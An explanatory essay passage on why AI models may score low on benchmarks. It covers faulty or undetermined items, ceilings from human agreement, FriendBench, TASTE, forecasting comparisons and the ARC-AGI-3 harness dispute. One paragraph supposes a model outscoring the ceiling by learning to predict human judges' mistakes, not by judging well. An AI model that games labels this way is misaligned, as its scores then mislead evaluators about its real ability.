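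*D* = 2*T* × Σ KL(observed rate, fitted rate)

Here *T* is the number of answers per model, the sum runs over the models, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probabilities differ. For example, suppose three models, from weakest to strongest, answer an item correctly 4, 16 and 6 times out of 20. The closest rates that never fall from one model to the next are 20%, 55% and 55%, and *D* is about 10.6. If the success rates already never fell, *D* would be 0. The method flags an item for review when simulations suggest that chance would produce a *D* at least that large no more than 5% of the time.

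It flagged 4–8% of the items in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 48–58% of those in GPQA. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 4% to 28% depending on the choice of models. The researchers looked at flagged items and found real faults, including wrong answer keys and duplicate options. One fault was in their own software, which had extracted the wrong answer from MATH.

A flag doesn't prove that an item is faulty. A sound question with a tempting wrong option can produce the same pattern, because a weak model that guesses among four options is right about 5 times in 20, while a stronger model that picks the tempting option every time is always wrong. The estimate of faulty items in GPQA's Diamond subset is about 8%, so it is very unlikely that half of GPQA is faulty.

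The method also misses one of the most damaging kinds of fault. If an open-ended problem has a wrong answer key, every model may score 0 out of 20. Success then doesn't fall as models get stronger, so *D* is 0 and the method doesn't flag the item. The method works better for multiple choice, where weak models sometimes match a wrong key by guessing and strong models avoid it because they know the right answer.

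## What if an item does not contain enough to settle its answer?

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and an item asks how the next toss will land. The best strategy is to answer "heads" every time, which scores 70% over many such items. Missing the other 30% doesn't show a lack of ability, because even an ideal solver can't expect to score higher. The answer key is correct, since it records how each toss landed, so the item is undetermined rather than faulty.

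Real items leave their answers open for several reasons. Some ask for a forecast, and the outcome may depend partly on chance. The wording of a question may be ambiguous, so that careful readers could understand it differently. Or the item may give too little evidence. For example, a short clip may not show whether two people are friends, even though that question has a definite answer.

Ambiguity is common in benchmarks on social judgement. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. Every item had a single listed answer. When 117 people rated the answer options on a scale from 0 to 100, their judgements matched the listed answer 69.7% of the time on average. On a benchmark about whether remarks are supportive, they matched it 45% of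 the time, which is worse than guessing.

One of those remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The key lists it as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, with a standard deviation of 22. This item is probably both faulty and undetermined. The average suggests the key should be changed, but people would still disagree about the remark afterwards. If 70% of readers favour one answer and 30% the other, a model's expected score against one randomly chosen reader can't exceed 70%. For subjective tasks like this, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the whole spread of human answers.

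### Estimating the ceiling from human agreement

When people supply the labels, we can use how often they agree to estimate the score ceiling. Suppose two equally good judges answer yes-or-no items independently, and each is right with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Solving for *a*, and assuming that the judges do better than guessing, gives

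*a* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

If the judges agree on 82% of the items, each judge is right 90% of the time. A perfect solver matches a judge's label only when that judge is right, so its expected score against one judge's labels is 90%.

The same reasoning lets us correct a model's score. If the model is right on a share *m* of the items, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's, it matches the labels on a share *S* = *ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*). Therefore

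*m* = (*S* − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1)

A model that matches these labels 66% of the time is right on (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80, or 70%, of the items, so errors in the labels lower its score by four points.

The correction is much larger when the judges agree less:

| How often two judges agree | Expected score of a perfect solver | True accuracy of a model that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 61% |
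| 77% | 87% | 64% |
| 60% | 72% | 72% |
| 53% | 62% | 91% |

A score of 60% can therefore come from a poor model or an excellent one. The last row is also very sensitive to small errors in measuring agreement. If the judges actually agreed 55% of the time, the model's accuracy would be about 82%.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate. If they aren't, 82% agreement could come from one judge who is always right and another who is right 82% of the time. A perfect solver would score 100% against the first judge's labels and 82% against the second's.

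The formula also assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated, and this assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose half of the items are obvious and the other half are coin flips. Two judges agree on 75% of all the items, so the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But a perfect solver can match only half of the coin flips, so the true ceiling is 75%.

Errors that judges share do even more damage. Suppose 20% of the items mislead every judge in the same way, and each judge is right on 90% of the rest. The judges agree 86% of the time, so the formula gives a ceiling of 92%. But only 72% of the labels are right, so a perfect solver would score only 72%. The shared errors raised the agreement rate, and adding more judges who make the same errors would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a way to check the labels that doesn't rely on such judges.

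### FriendBench

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had such a source. It tests whether people and models can tell if two speakers already know each other, using recordings of pairs whose history was on record. Each of the 96 items is a 20-second clip of two people discussing an either-or question, such as whether they would rather be able to fly or be invisible. Half of the pairs had met before and half were strangers. Every pair played the same game, so the topic provides little evidence of whether they had met, and a solver has to judge by how the two people interact.

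People read transcripts of the clips, listened to the sound alone, or watched the video with sound. Each format had its own panel of just over 90 US adults, and each person judged 32 clips. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to 26 models, of which nine worked from transcripts, 12 from audio and five from video.

| What they received | Average person | Majority vote of the panel | Best model |
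|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

With transcripts, neither the people nor any of the models did reliably better than guessing. Similar panels did better with sound and better still with video, so a lack of social skill doesn't explain the human result. The transcripts probably contain very little of the evidence people use. A text model's score of 50% here is therefore almost no evidence that it lacks social understanding.

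With video, the majority vote was 72% accurate, 11 points above the average person's 61%. The clips therefore contain evidence that individual viewers often miss, and the best estimate is that a solver can reach at least 72%. That figure is uncertain by about nine points either way because there are only 96 clips. The sample is also too small for any of the gaps between the majority vote and the best model to be statistically reliable.

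The models favoured one answer more than people did. The best video model recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other, compared with 74.5% and 70.2% for the human majority vote. The best text and audio models also leaned heavily towards "strangers", while people stayed close to balanced, with a slight lean towards "familiar" on transcripts. Other models had the opposite bias, and one audio model called every pair familiar.

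This bias lowers a model's score even when it can hear or see the difference between the two groups. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two things separately. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is

*d*′ = *z*(familiar pairs called familiar) − *z*(strangers called familiar)

where *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. It is zero for a solver who can't tell the groups apart, however often that solver says "strangers". The best audio model had a *d*′ of 1.21, against 0.68 for the majority vote on the same clips. Under the method's usual assumptions, a solver with that sensitivity and no bias would score about 73%, or six points more than the model did. So some of its failures came from demanding too much evidence before answering "familiar".

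People and models also tended to do worse on the same pairs. Among pairs with the same true answer, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.61 for transcripts, 0.58 for sound and 0.44 for video. Girard and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each true answer because a model that nearly always answers "strangers" gets nearly every pair of strangers right, which hides the similarity when all pairs are pooled.

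The result for transcripts suggests that a clip can be hard because its evidence is misleading, rather than because it has too little. People and models were both close to chance on the transcripts, yet they tended to be right and wrong on the same pairs. They must have been responding to the same features of the text, and those features often pointed to the wrong answer. A few pairs misled most people in all three forms. If 80% of viewers mistake two friends for strangers, any two viewers agree 68% of the time, the same as if 80% were right. We therefore need the record of who had met to tell whether most viewers were right.

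### TASTE

Many judgements have no such record. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals would be preferred by experienced researchers. A proposal is limited evidence because it describes the planned work but not its results.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each question and scored them alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The label for each pair of proposals comes from one researcher's revised scores, and a pair was included only if that researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. After a limit on how often one proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

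The selection made a large difference. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. At that level of agreement, according to the table above, even a perfect judge would match only about 62% of the labels, so a model that scored 60% might have excellent judgement. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the final 92 pairs at 77%.

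They had to simulate part of that estimate because the two proposals in a pair often answered different questions, so often no other researcher had read both. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. Leaving out ties, this covered 85 of the 92 pairs. The more usual method, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

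The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored as low as about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance and the other models' scores were indistinguishable from it. A model that reliably scored below 50% would be detecting something that matters to the researchers and choosing the opposite.

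The labels are not just noise, because other researchers scored 77%, far above the 50% expected by chance, even allowing for the small number of pairs. The proposals therefore contain information that researchers can often use to predict the label, and models that score near chance are failing to use it.

However, 77% is not the ceiling. If we treat it as the agreement between two equally good judges, a perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels, and Fable 5's true accuracy would be 64%. But the judges probably weren't equally good, since the labels come only from confident researchers and the comparison scores come from anyone. If the comparison scores identify the better proposal 80% of the time, the labels must be right 95% of the time. But all ten researchers came from two organisations and may share mistaken views about which research is promising, in which case the true ceiling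 could be well below 87%.

It also isn't clear how much of the disagreement a better judge could avoid. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which more careful reading would prevent. Another 23% came from different expectations about questions such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Those questions have answers, but the proposals don't contain them. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, and there may be no fact about which weighting is correct.

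Some of the models' failures also came from applying the wrong standard. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its research question, but the models often judged by this anyway. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few pairs, but the result suggests that some models can judge proposals better than their total scores imply.

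### Forecasting and chance

A forecast has the advantage that the answer eventually arrives. Forecasters usually give a probability, and the Brier score measures the squared distance between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time should answer 0.7, and will have an average Brier score of

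0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

No other answer does better on average. The remaining 0.21 is irreducible uncertainty, meaning error that no solver can avoid with the information available.

Elections are a less clear case. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports on forecasts of 16 races made the day before the vote. Good Judgment sells predictions by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.086, compared with 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket. If the Republican won the undecided race in Alaska, the scores would instead be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters gave the eventual winner in Iowa only a 52% chance. A forecaster with better polling might have been more confident, so we can't treat all of the remaining error as chance.

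ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a large-scale comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. A perfect forecaster scores 100% and an uninformed guess scores 50%, according to Epoch AI. Dominus (2026) reports that, on market questions, copying the market price scored 70.93 as of 11 August. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 75.60, and a system from Cassi AI scored 76.60.

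Chance accounts for some of the 23-point gap in Cassi's score, so the whole gap shouldn't be read as missing ability. The best human forecasters have a gap of about the same size, but matching them doesn't prove that Cassi has reached the ceiling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* treats the superforecasters as a reference point that AI systems may exceed. It found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several systems, including Cassi's and others from xAI and Google DeepMind.

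The comparison with current systems is indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The two groups answered different questions, and the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. The company's *Not So Fast* also objects that its forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the Institute acknowledges the age of the human data and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

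The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance, though four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot. In the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the professionals' lead had been between 8.9 and 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions.

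Better systems have removed nearly all of the bots' earlier deficit, so it can't have been irreducible. The remaining error in both groups' forecasts is harder to explain. The best people and the best systems may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or they may all rely on the same public information and miss the same things. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A system that copies the market will agree with it closely whether or not the market is right.

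### Does human agreement limit every solver?

A solver can score above 77% even if experts agree only 77% of the time and supply the labels themselves. In the example with 82% agreement, a perfect solver matches either judge 90% of the time. The judges match each other less often because both of them make mistakes.

A model can also exceed the estimated ceiling for a bad reason, by predicting the judges' mistakes. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' earlier preferences, the models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a researcher liked. A model that used such patterns well enough could match more labels than a perfect judge of research would.

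When the labels record facts, human agreement doesn't limit a model's score, because the model may use evidence that people miss. People could not tell friends from strangers in FriendBench's transcripts, but earlier research cited by Girard and colleagues found that speakers use richer vocabulary and more complex grammar with people they know. Twenty seconds of speech may be too short for these differences to help, but if it is long enough, a model that measured them could outscore every person on the panel.

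In TASTE, the same kind of insight could lower a model's score. If the model noticed a fatal flaw that the researchers had overlooked in one proposal, it would prefer the other, and the benchmark would mark its answer wrong. To give it credit, someone would have to carry out the research and see which proposal led to better results.

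## Could the cause be the way the model was tested?

A model can fail a sound item that it has the ability to solve if something about the test stops it from using that ability. Similarly, a person who can multiply any two numbers on paper will usually fail to multiply two five-digit numbers in their head. If we tested them without paper, we might wrongly conclude that they had never learned long multiplication.

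Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in 1965, when he separated people's knowledge of their language from the slips and lapses of memory that affect how they use it. A benchmark records only performance, so to infer a lack of competence from a low score, we have to rule out anything else that could have held the model back.

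### Matched constraints

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence. He wanted people and machines to be tested under the same constraints before anyone drew conclusions from a difference in their scores.

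Firestone's examples come from image recognition. An image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and "stripes" may not be on it. When it labels a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus, it seems to see the world very differently from a person, who would call it a pattern of stripes. But when Firestone and his colleague Zhenglong Zhou made people choose between labels from the machine's list, people tended to choose the same label as the machine.

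Researchers can also make the comparison fairer by giving the classifier a human limitation, which they can do by blurring the images it receives. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, while a classifier receives the exact value of every pixel and may react to patterns too faint for anyone to see.

We can always blame some feature of a test for a failure, so blaming the test only helps if we can name the constraint, remove it and see whether the result changes. For example, if someone can't multiply two numbers without paper, and still can't when we give them paper, the missing paper wasn't the reason.

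### The case of the nested sentences

An older dispute about grammar shows how much a mismatch can matter. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could choose the right verb forms in such sentences. They reported in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* that on the hardest sentences the models did worse than guessing, while people did better.

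However, only the people had received instructions and practice. Andrew Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, reran the test with a few example sentences in the prompt, much less material than the people's training. Large models then did better than the people, and handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

The handful of examples probably made the task clear to the models; it is very unlikely that they taught them English grammar. Lampinen also reexamined the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them. So practice seems to have mattered for people too, and the original comparison was partly between people who had practised and models that hadn't.

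### The ARC-AGI-3 harness dispute

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games with unstated rules. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, although people had finished all of them. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the same set and solved five games that no model had solved before. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed this lead to better logical reasoning.

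OpenAI found Sol's score puzzling, because the same model had proved a fifty-year-old conjecture and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. When its engineers looked at Sol's attempts, the model seemed unintelligent, because it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. But much of this behavior came from two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Second, once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record had room for only about 42 grids. Every environment has at least six levels, so a player who averaged more than about seven actions per level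 would have been unable to see its first moves by the end.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. The other, called compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. Sol scored 38.3% on the public set, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency, so a model could in principle triple its score by cutting its actions by 42%, without completing another level. Efficiency doesn't explain all of Sol's gain, though, because Sol also went from completing one level to all six in the game cd82. OpenAI gives only the combined effect of the two settings on the score, so we can't tell which setting mattered more.

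The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones, so the two scores don't show which model is better. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on one set and 7.8% on the other. But the article also raises a reasonable doubt about the July ranking, because ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, some of Opus 5's lead came from memory rather than reasoning.

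OpenAI sells the interface it was recommending, so it had an interest in the result. In September, ARC Prize ran its own comparison, testing GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra did far better with the adapter.

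ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December, and Faisal reports similar gaps for two more models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Which company is ahead depends on the harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%, which was 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The 97.7% must come from a different harness.

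### How much was the model and how much the harness?

The same page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, without naming the harness used for either score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. Without that information, a reader would naturally take the difference as progress between two generations of models. Constantin notes that the comparison spread widely, including in her own publication.

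Her headline goes too far in the other direction. With the standard harness, changing the model from Sol to Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37 points.

How much of the 92-point gain comes from the model and how much from the harness depends on which change is counted first. Counting the model first gives it 55 points and the harness 37. But suppose Sol would have scored 30% on these games with the adapter. Then counting the harness first would give it 22 points and the model 70. Both splits are correct, because the two changes interact, and a better memory helps a model more when the model has something useful to remember.

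### A missing ability or a missing memory?

The human baseline had correctly ruled out unsolvable games as the reason for Sol's low score in July. But Sol might have been unable to work out the rules, or it might have worked them out and then lost them, and the failures fitted both explanations equally well. Testing more people would not have shown which was right, because that depends on what happened during the model's run.

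Sol scores higher on the same games when its memory is restored. From the published gameplay logs, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Sol scored 35 points below that in the official harness and 10 points below it with the two settings that restore its memory. Restoring the memory therefore closed about 70% of the gap. The remaining 10 points might reflect a weaker ability, or some other mismatch, such as having to read the grid as text.

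Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, give another clue:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness and made almost no difference with the adapter. A likely explanation is that a model with a poor memory can partly make up for it by working out the same rules again, but this takes extra tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and time. Constantin reports that, on the runs that succeeded with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

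With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none. If the model really did no private reasoning in those runs, the adapter's advantage can't have come from preserving it. Keeping or summarising the record of the game may have been enough, or the model may have done its thinking in its visible output. Lack of memory is therefore a better explanation than lack of ability, but it is still unclear which kind of memory mattered.

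### Is it fair to give the model its memory?

Everyone on ARC Prize's human panel could remember between moves what they had tried and why, so by Firestone's standard a model should be able to do so too. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. On this view, the official harness tested Sol under conditions that it was not trained for and that few users would create.

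ARC Prize used a generic harness without tools or special features so that models' shortcomings would be easy to see and every company's model would face the same conditions. More fundamentally, a generally intelligent system should arguably cope with an awkward interface by itself. Deciding what is worth writing down is a useful ability, and the standard harness lets a model use it. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that good notes can help a model a great deal.

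Playing under the standard harness is similar to having a different person make each move, knowing only the recent moves and what earlier players chose to write down. A well-organised team might finish many of the games this way, but even brilliant players would fail if they wrote poor notes. A human score from these conditions would measure note-taking as well as puzzle-solving, and it would be the right one to compare with Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize's panel played under much easier conditions.

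The run with memory is more informative about why a model scored low, because it removes a constraint that the people never had. The standard harness is the right test of how well models manage with only their own notes, but a low score on it shouldn't be reported as an inability to learn the games.

### General settings and purpose-built harnesses

A test can let a model keep its memory without allowing every kind of help. In his response to OpenAI, which The Decoder quotes, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He rejects harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He concedes that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

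Three scores for the same model on the public games show why the line matters:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public set |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Kept reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema, built for ARC-AGI-3 | 95.4% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, the harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, as a way to make models play like physicists. With Schema, the model identifies the objects in the grid, writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. Schema doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

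Some of the gain came from the researchers rerunning Sol at maximum effort on every game where it had scored below 80 and keeping the better result. But most of the gain is probably due to the method. Sol could evidently write correct rules and plan with them once Schema supplied that approach, so it had those abilities. But it had not shown that it would choose the approach for itself, which is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

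Astra seems to have needed no such instruction. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. Schema's designers had to build something similar into their harness two months earlier. Astra's 99.9% is therefore better evidence of general ability than Sol's 95.4%, even setting aside that the two scores are for different sets of games.

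Many harnesses are harder to classify. The winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a complete history of what it has seen and done and lets it search that history with code, according to Faisal. The researchers developed the method for these games, but a searchable record would be useful for almost any long task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses with short runs of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Keeping files is a general technique, but telling the agent to sort its guesses into confirmed and rejected rules is closer to advice about the benchmark.

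Researchers can settle such cases by trying the harness on a benchmark its builders had never seen. If it helps there too, it is probably a general improvement, but if the gain disappears, it came from knowledge of the original games built into the harness.

Elaborate harnesses don't always help. ARC Prize notes that one prize-winning entry in the first round of its competition got its best score with all of its extra components turned off. A model that scores low with a complicated harness may therefore score higher with a simpler one.

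### What to check before blaming the model

The easiest check is to run the model again. If it fails an item once, its true success rate could be almost anything. If it fails 100 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3%. That limit may not hold under other conditions, because repeating a test also repeats its faults. A hundred more runs of Sol in the official harness would have had the same memory loss.

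Next, the testers can allow more computation and see whether the score rises. Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort in the standard harness but 62.7% at maximum effort. The run at maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 rather than $48,000, because a model that thinks harder finishes the games in fewer actions. If the score stays low however much the model thinks, a lack of computation is probably not the cause. That still doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, because more thinking can't recover an observation that the harness has deleted.

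It also helps to list the instructions, examples, tools, form of input, time, number of attempts and memory that people and the model each had. Any difference is a possible cause of the gap. The testers should then change these one at a time, or they may learn that the test was at fault without learning why. Lampinen could see one likely cause, which was that people had practised and models hadn't. For ARC-AGI-3, the list would have included memory from the start, as well as the form of input, because people saw a coloured picture and models read numbers.

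When a low score conflicts with a model's other results, it is especially worth checking how the model was tested. OpenAI started checking because a model that could prove theorems and finish long video games apparently couldn't play simple puzzles. Such a low score can still be accurate, since models are often good at one thing and surprisingly bad at another.

Finally, someone should read the failed attempts to see whether the model misunderstood the instructions, hit an output limit, or gave a correct answer in a form that the grader rejected. Transcripts can mislead, though. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarized the analysis as showing that three kinds of error explained the low scores. OpenAI's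 engineers started from ARC Prize's analysis, saw similarly confused play from Sol, and traced much of it to the harness.

Both readings can be partly right, since a model may both reason badly and forget. But a transcript of the model's reasoning looks much the same whether the model never learned a rule or learned it and the harness then deleted it. Readers need the exact text the model received before each move to tell these cases apart. If the model states a rule correctly at move 20 and the rule is missing from its input at move 21, the harness caused the model's confusion at move 21.

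## Do people and models find the same items hard?

A human baseline measures how hard an item is for people. A model's failure on an item looks like a weakness of the model if 95% of people solve it, but looks forgivable if only 5% do. Both judgements depend on the same items being hard for people and models. If they aren't, a human success still proves that an item is solvable, but the human score doesn't indicate how well a model should do.

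To test this, we need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the solvers' ability, because the people and models in a study usually differ in ability.

### Separating difficulty from ability

If 30% of schoolchildren and 80% of engineers solve the same equation, the solvers differ but the equation doesn't. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, handles this by giving each solver a number for ability and each item a number for difficulty, both on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the formula

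P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

Nobody can observe these numbers directly. Researchers start from a table of which solvers got which items right, and software finds the abilities and difficulties that make the table most probable. This works because the solver's ability cancels out when we compare two items. Suppose we look only at solvers who got exactly one of items A and B right. The number who got only A, divided by the number who got only B, should be about

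exp(difficulty of B − difficulty of A)

whether the solvers are strong or weak. If 60 solvers got only A and 20 got only B, the ratio is 3, so B is ln 3, or about 1.1 units, harder than A.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers have to choose a zero, for example by setting the average difficulty to 0. The choice doesn't matter within one group of solvers, but it causes problems when we compare two groups.

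### Harder for one group at equal ability

An item shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for models. A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving it, while a model with the same ability has a 27% chance.

Makers of school tests look for unfair questions by checking whether an item is harder for one group than for equally able people in another. For instance, a probability problem about cricket may be harder for children who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at probability. A difference in success rates isn't enough to show that an item is unfair, because one group may be weaker at everything. The usual method therefore compares how solvers from each group with the same total score did on the item.

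Comparing two items also works here. Suppose that among people, 60 got only A right and 20 got only B right, while among models, 20 got only A right and 60 got only B right. B is then 1.1 units harder than A for people, and A is 1.1 units harder than B for models. A difference in overall ability between people and models could not produce this reversal, because ability cancels out of the ratio of the two counts in each group.

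### Can people and models share an ability scale?

Matching solvers by total score assumes that the total means the same thing for both groups. Consider an invented test with three arithmetic items and three picture items:

| | Arithmetic items | Picture items | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A typical model | 88% | 12% | 50% |

The person and the model have the same total score, so by the usual test they are equally able, and the arithmetic items are 2 units easier for the model and the picture items 2 units harder. If we instead assume that the arithmetic items are equally hard for both, the model is 2 units more able than the person, and the picture items are 4 units harder for models. If we assume that the picture items are equally hard for both, the model is 2 units less able, and the arithmetic items are 4 units easier for models. All three descriptions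 fit the scores equally well.

A shared ability scale for people and models makes sense only for a set of items that both would put in roughly the same order of difficulty, and we have to check this for each set. When a school test compares two groups of students, we can usually assume that most questions work alike for both, so the few that don't stand out. That assumption isn't safe when we compare people with models. Even models alone may need more than one scale. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) lists its use of a single ability per model as a limitation, since broad benchmarks may draw on several abilities.

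### Studies that compare the two orders

The largest comparison, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), found little agreement. The researchers fitted the Rasch model to each of six datasets, using answers already on a public leaderboard from at least 4,354 language models per dataset. They then compared the resulting difficulties with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question or answer.

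They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the items in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Most of the correlations were close to zero. These are among the highest and lowest:

| Sign of difficulty for people | Dataset | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | MATH | 0.56 |
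| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | GPQA (extended set) | −0.17 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro, on many academic subjects | −0.28 |

Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.56 means that if we pick two problems at random, the one with the longer answer is harder for models about 70% of the time. With no correlation, it would be harder half the time.

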